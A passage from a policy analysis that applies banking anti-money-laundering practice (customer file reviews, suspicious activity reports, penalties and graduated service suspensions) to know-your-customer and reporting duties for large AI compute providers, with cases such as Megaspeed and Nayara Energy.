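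In addition to scheduled reviews, Article 26(3) requires a bank to review a customer's file when the customer's relevant circumstances change or when the bank learns a relevant fact about the customer. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* lists the triggers that the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority proposed in June 2026, including changes in identity, ownership, legal status or business activity, unusual behaviour, and bad press. The authority would not make banks collect a new passport copy every time an old one expires. The same exemption would be sensible for compute providers, since a passport's expiry does not change an administrator's identity.

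US regulators set no fixed interval for re-verifying customers. EY's *Reassessing know your customer refresh*, a consultancy's guide to US practice in 2024, describes corporate banks that review customers every one, three or five years depending on risk, and others that review lower-risk customers only when an event prompts it. Some retail banks write to customers and treat silence as confirmation that nothing has changed.

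Until February 2026, US banks had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened an account, even if it already had one. Since 2018 they had been able to reuse the earlier information if the customer confirmed it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, ended the requirement in *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026). Banks must now do the check when a company opens its first account, when they know of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk-based procedures call for it. In the last case, the customer need only confirm, even orally, that the earlier information is still correct.

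FinCEN conceded that the repeated checks "may generate useful information" but considered them a poor fit with a risk-based approach. Banks had complained that large companies open accounts all the time. That complaint is weaker for compute, because an order for 2,000 more chips is a much bigger event than a new bank account, but it is still a good argument against reopening a cloud customer's file for every small order.

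### What bank reviews find and what they cost

There is very little public evidence on how often a bank's file review finds a material change. EY advises banks to measure this rate. It calls a review "productive" if it leads to a material update, a new risk rating or more suspicious activity reports, and "administrative" otherwise. EY, which advises banks on redesigning box-ticking programs, believes that such programs mostly produce administrative reviews, but it gives no figures.

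The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) argues in *Ongoing due diligence* that periodic reviews add less as banks get better at monitoring customers, and it favours moving gradually to reviews triggered by events. This conclusion is plausible, though the association's members have an interest in it because they pay for the reviews.

In *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) reports that it found no evaluation of the results of the whole anti-money-laundering effort. Eight banks spent about €1.6 billion on this work in 2024, up from €1.16 billion in 2021, and employed the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff. File reviews account for only part of that spending and staffing. The auditors also saw signs of discrimination, with mosques facing much more trouble from bank checks than Catholic and Protestant churches. A compute provider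 could avoid some of these problems by basing its review schedule on how many chips a customer rents.

Fenergo, which sells software for customer checks, surveyed more than 1,100 bank executives and put the average cost of reviewing a corporate client at $2,598, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Research* (2023). A year later, Fenergo estimated that reviews of new and existing customers cost a commercial bank $175 million a year (FF News, 2024). In an older industry survey, *KYC Compliance*, renewing a customer's file took an average of 20 days and three contacts with the customer.

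Yearly reviews of 50 high-compute customers would cost about $130,000 at Fenergo's price, so cost is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that the reviews may come too late.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

If a change is equally likely on any day and the provider notices it only at the next review, the change goes unnoticed for half the time between reviews on average. For yearly reviews, that is six months.

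A training run of *D* days can begin and end between two reviews if it starts in the first *T* − *D* days after a review. For a 90-day run and yearly reviews, the chance of this is:

(365 − 90) ÷ 365 ≈ 75%

The same calculation for other intervals gives the results below. The 23-day run is the one from the earlier example of a testable declaration.

| Time between reviews | Average delay before the provider notices | Chance that a 90-day run falls between reviews | Chance that a 23-day run does |
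|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 95% | 99% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 75% | 94% |
| 3 months | 46 days | 1% | 75% |
| 1 month | 15 days | 0% | 24% |

A quarterly review would nearly always begin during a 90-day run, but on average the run would be half finished by then. If the review took 20 days, about 24 days of the run would remain. Reviewing every file monthly would be faster but impractical, since each review would end only about 10 days before the next began.

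These figures overstate how well scheduled reviews work, because they assume that a customer with something to hide starts on a random day. If the customer knows that the provider reviews its file every January, it can wait until February and have nearly a year before the next review. The provider could vary the dates within the maximum interval.

A review can also miss a training run that has already finished. If the reviewer asks only what the chips are doing now, a customer that has gone back to serving its old model can truthfully answer "inference". The reviewer needs to ask what has changed since the last review and compare the answer with the machine records for the whole period.

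Calendar renewal is better suited to ownership than to workloads, because a company that changes hands usually stays with its new owner. A yearly review would probably find the new owner, though late.

### Renewing the file after an event

With event triggers, the delay depends on how soon someone learns of the change and reports it. For example, a contract might require the customer to report a new parent company within ten days. If every customer complied, the average delay would fall from six months to ten days or less.

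Many would not. The Paypers reports surveys from 2017 in which only 30% of corporate customers said they told their banks about all material changes, and only 8% of banks thought their clients were proactive about it. The surveys are old, and they counted companies, not changes. But they suggest how badly a trigger could work if it relied on customers alone. Suppose customers reported 30% of changes after ten days, and the rest waited for a yearly review:

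0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 182.5 ≈ 131 days

If customers or the provider's own staff caught 90% of changes within ten days, the average delay in detecting a change would be about 27 days. That is shorter than with quarterly reviews and no triggers, and it takes much less work. The provider would therefore gain more from catching changes reliably than from reviewing customers more often.

How reliably it can do so depends on the event:

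| Event | Who is likely to know first | What the provider should renew |
|---|---|---|
| New owner or parent company | The customer; later, a company register or the press | The ownership chain and the location of the headquarters |
| New intermediary or end user | The customer or the intermediary | The identity and ownership of the new party, and its purpose |
| Large expansion | The provider, which has to supply the chips | The whole file |
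| Change of workload | The customer; the provider too, if a usage alert reaches the right staff | The declared purpose |
| New name on a government list | Anyone who checks the list | Whether the provider may continue to serve the customer |

Checks triggered by list changes are the easiest to automate. The European Union will require banks to check their customers again after every new financial sanctions designation, and a provider could do the same whenever the US government adds names to the Entity List. A single search at signing would have missed the listing of the University of Science and Technology of China a month later. But a repeat search can only match names already in the provider's file. A provider that had recorded Speedmatrix but not its customer Apex would have found no match if the government had listed Apex alone.

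New end users are much harder to detect, because an intermediary can replace one without signing anything new with the provider. The cloud rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 would have had this problem. It would have let providers skip verification for US customers until a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold some of it to a foreign person. Any new beneficial owner would have had to go through the same identification as the person who opened the account. But the customer would usually have known about such a change well before the provider.

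An alert also has to reach someone who can reopen the customer's file. EY warns banks that event-driven renewal depends on connecting systems that often run separately, such as news searches, transaction alerts and customer risk ratings. A cloud company's engineers and compliance staff may keep separate records, and two sales offices may hold separate files on companies with the same parent. The provider would need one file for the whole corporate group so that a change one office learned about would trigger a review of the customers both offices serve.

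Event-driven renewal reduces work. McKinsey's *Five actions to build next-generation know-your-customer capabilities* describes a bank McKinsey advised, which renews low-risk customers' files only after certain triggers. After refining its policies and sharing data better, the bank needed to contact customers about 40% less often. That figure measures saved effort, not whether the bank found more changes or missed some.

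Some changes produce no event that a supplier would notice. When Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Apex in June 2024, its shareholders stayed the same, and it had little reason to tell Nvidia. A yearly review that included Malaysian company filings would have found the pledge by June 2025 at the latest. A review in the summer of 2024 could have made a large difference, but one in June 2025 would have come too late, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

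EY recommends reviewing lower-risk customers when a trigger event occurs and higher-risk customers on a schedule. The EU combines both methods, which seems better for high-compute customers because there are few of them and each mistake could involve thousands of chips.

### When a sale already reopens the file

A provider reviews a customer's file for its own reasons when their contract ends. But CoreWeave's contracts last about five years on average, which is the longest the EU lets banks go between reviews of ordinary customers. Reviewing files only at renewal would therefore be far too infrequent under the EU's standard for higher-risk customers.

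Expansions are more frequent, at least for developers that are growing. An expansion is a good time to ask questions because the customer wants more chips and the provider has not yet handed them over. Finance will probably recheck the customer's credit, and the sales team will ask what the new chips are for, but they may not ask whether the answers about the old chips are still true. A developer that adds 1,000 chips for training could have moved its original 4,000 from inference to training months earlier, and the provider's file would be correct only about the new order.

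A duty could require full re-verification for any order that crosses a legal threshold, as well as for any that increases the customer's capacity by, say, a quarter. A percentage alone would be a poor test because a Chinese-owned customer that goes from 700 H200 chips to 760 grows by less than 9% but crosses the limit in the 2026 remote access rule.

A trigger based on the number of chips would miss a customer that changes owners but keeps the same number. The change-of-use clause in the remote access rule gives the provider a strong reason to find out about a new owner, but sets no deadline for asking. The annual certification in the 2024 proposal would not have filled this gap, because it covered the provider's program rather than each customer's file. A separate duty to review each customer's ownership every year would fill it. This duty would matter most for lesser-known private companies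 on long contracts, since the press would soon report a change of control at a famous laboratory.

The provider could keep the yearly review short by doing part of it without the customer. Its staff could look up each company in the ownership chain, search for new creditors, and compare recent payments with those from the previous year. The kind of telephone confirmation FinCEN accepts would add little by itself.

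Intermediaries need to be re-verified more often, because their end users can change within days. An intermediary could send an updated monthly list of end users with more than 100 chips, and report any new end user above a higher limit before giving it access. The provider or an independent auditor would then need to verify only the changes to the list.

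## Reports to the regulator

A provider with an up-to-date file on a customer may know things that no official does. A reporting duty would require the provider to pass some of that information to the government.

US banks send the government two main kinds of report. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however ordinary the transaction. The bank uses its judgement to decide whether activity is suspicious enough to require a suspicious activity report (SAR), and the sum involved can be as low as $5,000.

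Suppose a restaurant deposits $12,000 in cash every Monday. Its bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) each week. If the owner switches to $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, the CTRs stop, but the bank may suspect that the owner is splitting the money to avoid them and file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Splitting deposits to avoid reports is called structuring and is itself a crime. According to *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), the United States introduced the SAR in 1996 because criminals could easily stay below a fixed limit. Regulators left "suspicious" vague so that nobody could learn exactly how to avoid a report.

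### How a bank files a SAR

The US federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to file a SAR if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things. The first is that the money comes from crime or that someone is trying to disguise its origin. The second is that the transaction is designed to evade the reporting rules. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The third is the closest to what a compute provider would face when a customer's machines don't do what the customer said they would.

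The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts. If it cannot identify a suspect, it can take another 30 days. When a crime needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

On the form, the bank identifies the people and accounts involved, gives dates and amounts, and explains in a written narrative why the activity is suspicious. Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that filling in the form takes half an hour to three hours. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years and has to hand them over if investigators ask.

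A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), or disclose anything that would reveal it, because a warned suspect could destroy evidence or move the money. Banks had asked how much they could still say to customers during a fraud investigation. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN and the bank regulators issued in September, confirms that they may discuss the underlying facts. A bank can ask where a payment came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, even if the customer might then guess that a SAR exists.

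The law also protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. A compute provider would need similar protection, since it may have promised in its contracts to keep customers' information confidential.

SARs go into a FinCEN database that investigators, regulators and national security officials at 464 agencies can search. More than 13,000 SARs arrive on an average day, so officials probably open many of them only if a later search matches a name in them.

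### What 26 million reports a year are worth

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN reports that about 1.25 million of the SARs, roughly a quarter, mentioned structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a CTR.

Estimates of how useful the reports are depend on who produced them and what they counted. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks and wants lighter duties, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. The true rate of use is probably higher, because investigators can use a SAR without contacting the bank.

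The Government Accountability Office has no similar stake in the answer. In a survey it published in 2020, about 72% of investigators and other staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. However, its 2024 review of CTRs found that users of FinCEN's search tool had opened only about 5% of those filed over ten years. That figure leaves out agencies that search the data through their own systems, and those agencies now make 96% of all searches.

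FinCEN collects the reports and has an interest in showing that they matter. In its survey, 91% of users called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey shows. The more informative figures in its review come from IRS criminal investigators. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had a bank report on the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. Of the cases that began with a report, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report (SAR) and 9.2% with a currency transaction report (CTR), so SARs prompted about 10% of all new cases and CTRs about 1%.

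Bank reports therefore seem to help much more often when investigators already have a name to look up. Similarly, with reports on compute, an official might hear about an unfamiliar company and find that two providers have already reported large contracts with it.

The threshold for currency transaction reports has stayed at $10,000 since the 1970s, when that sum was worth over $70,000 in today's money. Because of inflation, the reports now cover transactions of much smaller real value. Similarly, as chips get faster, customers would need fewer of them to reach a fixed compute threshold. A customer needs less than half as many B200s as H200s to reach the limit in the 2026 remote access rule. A regulator would have to raise the threshold regularly to keep covering the same kind of customer.

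### How heavier fines can produce worse reports

A reporting duty without penalties is easy to ignore. Few banks complied in the first decade of the Bank Secrecy Act, when regulators did not enforce it. Egan and Heim recount that a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, but also to more evasion by customers.

Takáts shows how penalties can be too high. In his model, a bank decides whether to check a transaction and then whether to report it. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank did not report, but the bank faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

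Suppose 100 of every 10,000 transactions are money laundering and the rest are legitimate, and the bank's checks classify 90% of each kind correctly. The bank flags 90 laundering transactions and 990 legitimate ones. If it reports only these, about 8.3% of its 1,080 reports are correct, compared with 1% if it picked transactions at random.

Now suppose that each check costs $10, each report costs $100, and investigators uncover the truth about 1% of unreported transactions. Checking everything and reporting what it flags costs the bank $208,000 per 10,000 transactions, and saves it an average of 0.9 fines. Below a certain fine, it is cheaper not to check at all:

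$208,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $231,000

The 8,920 transactions that the bank did not flag still include 10 cases of money laundering. It will report these transactions too if the expected fine exceeds the $100 cost of a report:

fine × (10 ÷ 8,920) × 0.01 > $100, or a fine above about $8.9 million

At that point the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. Each reported transaction has a 1% chance of being money laundering, which is what the government would have assumed without the report. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". Prosecutors catch no more money launderers than they would with no reports, even though the bank has paid to produce 10,000 of them.

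Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit to about $17.8 million, because the bank would think harder before filing. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because investigators search harder for those on their own, so a bank that fails to report them is already more likely to be caught.

The model assumes that a bank cannot convey how suspicious it is. That is roughly true when a bank files a short form among millions of others, but much less true when a cloud provider can explain its concerns to an official by telephone.

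Real banks do not always behave as the model predicts. Takáts found that fines and reports both rose in the United States after 2001 while money laundering prosecutions fell, which fits the model but could have other causes. The evidence from Italy conflicts. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, not only more low-quality ones. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded from Italian data for 2009 to 2012 that bankers were probably over-reporting, but probably also missing fewer real cases.

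The more favourable finding, from Gara and colleagues, is somewhat stronger because they had data on the quality of the reports, whereas dalla Pellegrina and colleagues inferred part of their result from a model. But Gara and colleagues studied inspections, and an inspector can tell a bank that its reports are poor, while a fine for failing to report gives the bank no such feedback.

### Recent changes to the US rules

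US regulators have been trying to reduce needless suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025) says that a cash transaction close to $10,000 is not suspicious merely because of its size. It also says that banks need not record why they decided against filing a SAR, or carry out a separate review of a customer after filing one. Those reviews grew out of FinCEN's suggestion in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, which people came to treat as a requirement. Suggestions in guidance for compute providers are likely to be treated the same way.

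In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate their programs on higher-risk activity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July that would focus its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports.

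This is close to Takáts's advice to reduce penalties for failing to report, but FinCEN still imposes large ones. Its penalties totaled over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from TD Bank, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a securities broker. A bank's compliance officer may reasonably decide that it is still safer to file an unnecessary suspicious activity report than to risk missing a required one.

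### Duties to report outside banking

Other industries have reporting duties too, and they differ most in whether a company has to look for anything.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Does the company have to look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARs by US banks | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect | 30 days, or 60 with no suspect | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material on US online services | Actual knowledge | As soon as reasonably possible | No |
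| Threats to life under the EU's Digital Services Act | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion | Promptly | No general duty |
| Suspicious purchases of explosives precursors in the EU | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | 24 hours | Yes |

US online services send reports of child sexual abuse material to a non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. The center received about 36 million reports in 2023. A 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police struggled to tell which reports needed urgent attention, partly because companies left important fields on the form empty. Reports about compute customers would be easier to prioritize if the regulator and the providers' engineers agreed on a few required fields in advance.

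The Digital Services Act applies to companies that host other people's information, including cloud companies. If one of them learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must tell the police or the courts. Some compute providers therefore already have a duty to report in Europe, but they would rarely see the relevant information because they do not normally look at what customers store.

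The explosives rule is the closest to a compute report. Some ordinary chemicals, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, can be used to make bombs. EU sellers must have procedures for spotting suspicious orders, and the law gives examples: a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to prove their identity or insists on an odd method of payment. Sellers can treat an order as suspicious without evidence of a bomb. A compute provider could watch for much the same signs without examining anyone's AI model.

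### When it pays not to know

The 2024 proposed cloud rule would have required providers to report only the training runs they knew about, so a provider could have avoided the duty by knowing less. A provider that built a good system for recognising training runs would have had more to report, and more ways to break the law, than one that looked only at its billing records.

In Takáts's model, if a bank can be fined only over facts it knew, it can avoid fines and save the cost of checking by never checking transactions. Raising the fine makes no difference, because the bank never has to pay it.

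The number of reports a company files can depend heavily on whether it searches for abuse. In 2023, Facebook filed about 17.8 million child protection reports and Apple filed 267. Their services are very different, but a major reason for the gap is that Apple did not scan the photos its customers stored online. Apple made this choice for privacy reasons, and US law allowed it. Requiring such scans would also raise a constitutional problem, because courts might treat a company that the government forces to search private files as an agent of the government, which normally needs a warrant.

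The export rules already count deliberate ignorance as knowledge and require companies to follow up warning signs, so defenders of a knowledge trigger can point to them in reply. These rules cover a provider that notices something strange and ignores it, but they less clearly cover one that notices nothing because it never compares its machine records with what customers declared.

A duty to inquire would be stronger if it specified when providers must inquire. For example, the rule could require every provider to compare each customer's machine use with the customer's declaration once a week, using readings the provider already collects. Failing to make the comparison would then be a violation, whatever the provider knew.

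A size trigger is a simpler way to avoid the problem, because a provider cannot claim that it didn't know about a contract it signed. Even a landlord that does not know how many chips its tenant has could report the tenant's electricity use. However, a size trigger misses customers who split their orders, and it cannot show that a declared purpose is false. A sensible scheme would therefore require routine reports based on size and reports of suspicion based on specific warning signs.

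### What a compute report could look like

The routine report might apply above 100 million TPP, which is about 2,778 B200 chips. For a landlord, the equivalent threshold would be roughly 5 megawatts of AI servers, excluding cooling. The provider would file the report within five working days of signing the contract, and before the customer gets access. The report would list the customer's name and ultimate parent, any large end users, the number and type of chips, their location, the dates and the declared purpose. The provider would update it after a change of parent, a new large end user or an expansion of more than a quarter.

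These facts need no secrecy towards the customer, who could even check the report for errors before the provider sends it.

Reports of suspicion need a shorter deadline than a bank's 30 days. The 23-day training run in the earlier example would be finished by then, and a 90-day run would be a third complete. The events and deadlines might be:

| Observable event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer cannot document part of its ownership chain, or explain why an unrelated company is paying | Five working days after the customer's time to answer runs out |
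| More than 500 chips train a model for over a week although the customer declared only inference, and it gives no convincing explanation | 72 hours |
| The provider discovers a large end user that an intermediary did not disclose | 72 hours |
| Several accounts with the same administrator or payer together exceed the threshold | 72 hours |
| The machines appear to be taking part in a cyberattack | Same day, by telephone |

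If a provider noticed undeclared training after a week and reported it three days later, more than half of a 23-day run would remain, and almost 90% of a 90-day run. The reporting period should start when staff confirm the facts, because an automated alert may be false, but the rule would also need to limit how long staff can take to confirm them.

The provider should normally ask the customer to explain unexpected activity before reporting it, because most of it will be harmless. FinCEN lets a bank discuss the facts behind a suspicious activity report with a customer, but not reveal whether a report exists, and the same distinction would work here. An engineer can ask why 3,500 chips have switched to training without mentioning that the company may tell the government.

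In the United States, the Commerce Department is the obvious agency to receive the reports, because its BIS already handles licences for AI chips. But Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would fully solve this. BIS also specialises in exports, not in judging whether an AI model is dangerous. One office could receive all the reports and send those about ownership to BIS, those about training runs to the government's AI specialists and those about cyberattacks to the FBI.

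Data centers abroad are harder to cover. One existing model is the US Data Center Validated End User program, which requires approved foreign data centers to keep inventories of their chips and report to BIS twice a year. In banking, 182 national agencies like FinCEN exchange information through the Egmont Group. FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign counterparts in fiscal 2025. A Malaysian official who learned of a suspicious compute customer in Johor would have no comparable channel for checking whether that customer also rents chips in Texas.

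Each report of suspicion could go to a named official, who would have to tell the provider within, say, five working days that the government has no concerns, needs more information or is investigating. The official might sometimes have to keep an investigation secret to protect it. Twice a year, the regulator could tell providers which kinds of report had been useful and stop asking for kinds that had never helped.

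The government could also ask every large compute provider whether it serves a particular suspicious company. This might find a customer that had kept each of its contracts below the reporting threshold. FinCEN makes similar requests of financial institutions under a power known as section 314(a). In fiscal 2025, it asked them about 6,883 people and organisations suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive matches.

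Voluntary sharing between companies has a more modest record. More than 7,200 US financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected money laundering, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mention such an exchange. Proposals for cloud providers to compare customer lists may need to make the comparison mandatory, or at least assign it to a central office.

### Would a small upper tier avoid the flood?

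Nobody has published a count of customers above 100 million TPP, so any test has to assume one. Suppose there are 1,000 such customers and providers file three routine reports a year on each, or 3,000 reports a year in total. Suppose also that 10 of these customers are seriously misleading their providers, and that providers judge customers as accurately as the bank in the earlier example. The providers would then report 9 of the 10, along with 99 honest customers.

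The share of correct reports is 8.3%, the same as in the bank example, because having fewer customers does not improve the providers' judgement. But officials can investigate all 108 reports, which they could not do with 4.8 million SARs. At 40 hours for each report of suspicion and one hour for each routine report, the work would take four or five full-time staff. Even if frightened providers reported all 1,000 customers as suspicious, the office would need about 25 people, which is wasteful but possible.

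If the tier grew, the regulator would again receive too many reports. With the same accuracy and the same share of misleading customers, a duty covering a million ordinary cloud customers would produce about 99,000 false suspicions. Vague triggers could also produce too many reports in a small tier. If providers had to report every change of workload, and each customer had one a week, officials would receive 52,000 reports a year, more than the roughly 40,000 licence applications that BIS handles.

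Regulators can lower a reporting threshold for a limited time and place. FinCEN has ordered money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027. When it renewed the order in September 2026, it narrowed the area from whole counties to particular zip codes. Commerce could do something similar for AI chips in a region where it suspects smuggling.

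Routine reports on the same few laboratories could become tedious. Federal regulations in the eCFR exempt banks from filing currency transaction reports on certain customers, but a full exemption for famous AI companies would defeat the aim of giving the government notice of frontier training. Those companies' providers could instead send a quarterly schedule rather than a report for each expansion.

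A small number of reports also makes each one more sensitive. A list of every large training run planned for the next year would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and it could leak. In 2020, journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 secret SARs, and a FinCEN official went to prison for disclosing SARs. Commerce could reduce the risk by collecting start dates and chip counts but no technical details of the models, and by letting few people see the full list.

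### When the provider already knows

A report on a well-known laboratory's latest contract may add little to what newspapers have already published. It would be useful mainly for the exact dates and for working out the total computing power rented across providers, since OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several. A provider can often refuse an order from a customer on the Entity List without the regulator's help, but a report could still show officials that a blacklisted company is looking for chips.

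Reports are most useful when a provider knows something troubling about an obscure customer that nobody else knows. Nvidia came close to this position when it stopped selling to Megaspeed without telling the US government.

The government was already investigating Megaspeed, so a report from Nvidia might not have changed anything. But investigators would have learned from it that Nvidia had tried and failed to look at the chips, and officials could have warned the other companies still selling to Megaspeed.

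## Refusal, suspension and termination of service

A provider with doubts about a customer must decide whether to serve it, even if the provider has already reported them. Refusing a new customer is fairly simple, because the provider has not yet committed any chips. Cutting off an existing customer can stop work worth millions of dollars, so the provider also needs milder responses.

### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

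The stronger the response, the more evidence the provider should have. A workable scale might be:

| Response | What happens | Evidence needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Service continues as before | A gap or mismatch in the customer's file | Ten working days to answer |
| Hold on new capacity | Existing chips keep running, but the provider adds no more | An important question that the customer has not answered | Until the customer answers |
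| Usage cap | The customer gets fewer chips, or may not use them for certain work | Facts that tie the concern to the amount or type of computing | Monthly review |
| Suspension | Access stops, but the provider keeps the data and the contract stays in force | Records that point to a serious breach, or signs of immediate harm | Five days, unless a senior manager extends it |
| Termination | The contract ends, and the provider returns or deletes the data | A confirmed serious breach or a legal ban | Permanent, unless an appeal succeeds |

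Providers need a scale mainly because most suspicions are wrong. In the earlier example of reports to a regulator, providers suspected 9 dishonest customers and 99 honest ones. If each customer had 4,000 B200 chips at $4 per chip hour, a five-day suspension would waste $1.92 million of computing time per customer. Suspending all 108 would cost honest customers about $21 million for each dishonest customer suspended. Writing to them all instead would cost almost nothing and would probably clear many of the honest ones.

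A cap on computing power works only when the concern depends on how much the customer uses. A provider that cannot yet rule out a Chinese parent company could limit the customer to 700 H200 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP. That amount is below the limit in the 2026 remote access rule if the data center serves no other such companies. A cap would do little about a cyberattack, which may need only a few machines, so the provider should suspend the machines involved immediately and investigate within hours.

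The government may sometimes want a provider to keep serving a suspicious customer. US investigators can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open so they can watch it, although the bank does not have to agree. Investigators might similarly learn more from a compute customer that does not know anyone suspects it.

### Failed checks, silence and legal bans

A customer can fail a check because it lied or because the evidence is unavailable. A forged passport is a good reason to refuse the customer outright. But if a shareholder is registered in a country with secret company records, the customer may have done nothing wrong. In that case, the provider could accept other evidence, such as audited accounts, or give the customer access to fewer chips.

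A customer that refuses to answer may also have an honest reason. It may have promised an investor confidentiality, or be protecting trade secrets from a provider that competes with it. If it also refuses to answer an independent auditor, the provider can reasonably stop selling it more capacity and decline to renew the contract. Refusal alone is weak grounds for ending a contract early, unless the contract requires the customer to answer such questions.

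A customer's explanation makes no difference when the law forbids the service, but the provider needs to know exactly what the law forbids. A US company generally may not deal with a customer under full Treasury sanctions and must freeze the customer's property, so it could not simply refund a $63 million deposit from that customer. The Entity List is narrower, because it restricts supplies of goods, software and technology. The 2026 remote access rule depends on quantity and allows for licences, so a cap or a licence might be enough to comply.

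### When a government names the customer

The clearest recent example of a government naming customers is in Malaysia. On 24 November 2026, the day after the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a notice to all data center operators in the country. News reports differed on whether the notice was an order. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) uses "orders" in its headline, but the article mentions only a notice from Mida, the country's investment authority.

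The Malaysian ministry's notice to data center operators was advisory. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry as saying that the notice would inform operators of the listing and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. Bakri (2026), in *Elak beri sewa ruang kepada tujuh syarikat disenarai hitam AS*, also used the Malay word for "advised". The ministry did threaten action, but Tan quotes it as referring to parties "found to have contravened any laws", which is not the same as ignoring the notice. No binding order appears to have followed by early December.

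According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the US listing requires a licence to supply the companies with anything covered by US export rules, and officials will deny applications by default. The listing doesn't directly require a Malaysian landlord to evict a tenant. But US rules also forbid anyone to store or service a chip they know was exported illegally, so a landlord with doubts about a tenant's chips had its own reason to act.

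Operators also have strong commercial reasons to follow the advice. Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the new US curbs threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand. An operator that needs more American chips would be unwise to keep a blacklisted tenant. Blacklisted tenants are easy to identify because the notice lists only seven names, but checking for those names would not catch a new company with the same owners.

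A government list can also lead a provider to do more than the law requires. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara's staff lost access to their email and company data. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, which could not retrieve the earlier emails and data, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

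Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice of the case, before the scheduled hearing. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reports that no US or Indian law had required the suspension. Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but its lawyer had told the judge that the matter was resolved, so the court does not seem to have decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services.

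Microsoft's caution was understandable, because its large European operations must obey EU sanctions. But it could have asked the authorities first, or stopped adding services while leaving the existing ones running. Nayara could replace its email provider in days but not its old data, so a provider that suspends a customer over an unclear legal question should let it keep copying its files wherever the law allows.

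### When the provider has to judge for itself

In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later, Microsoft, whose terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. It found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get.

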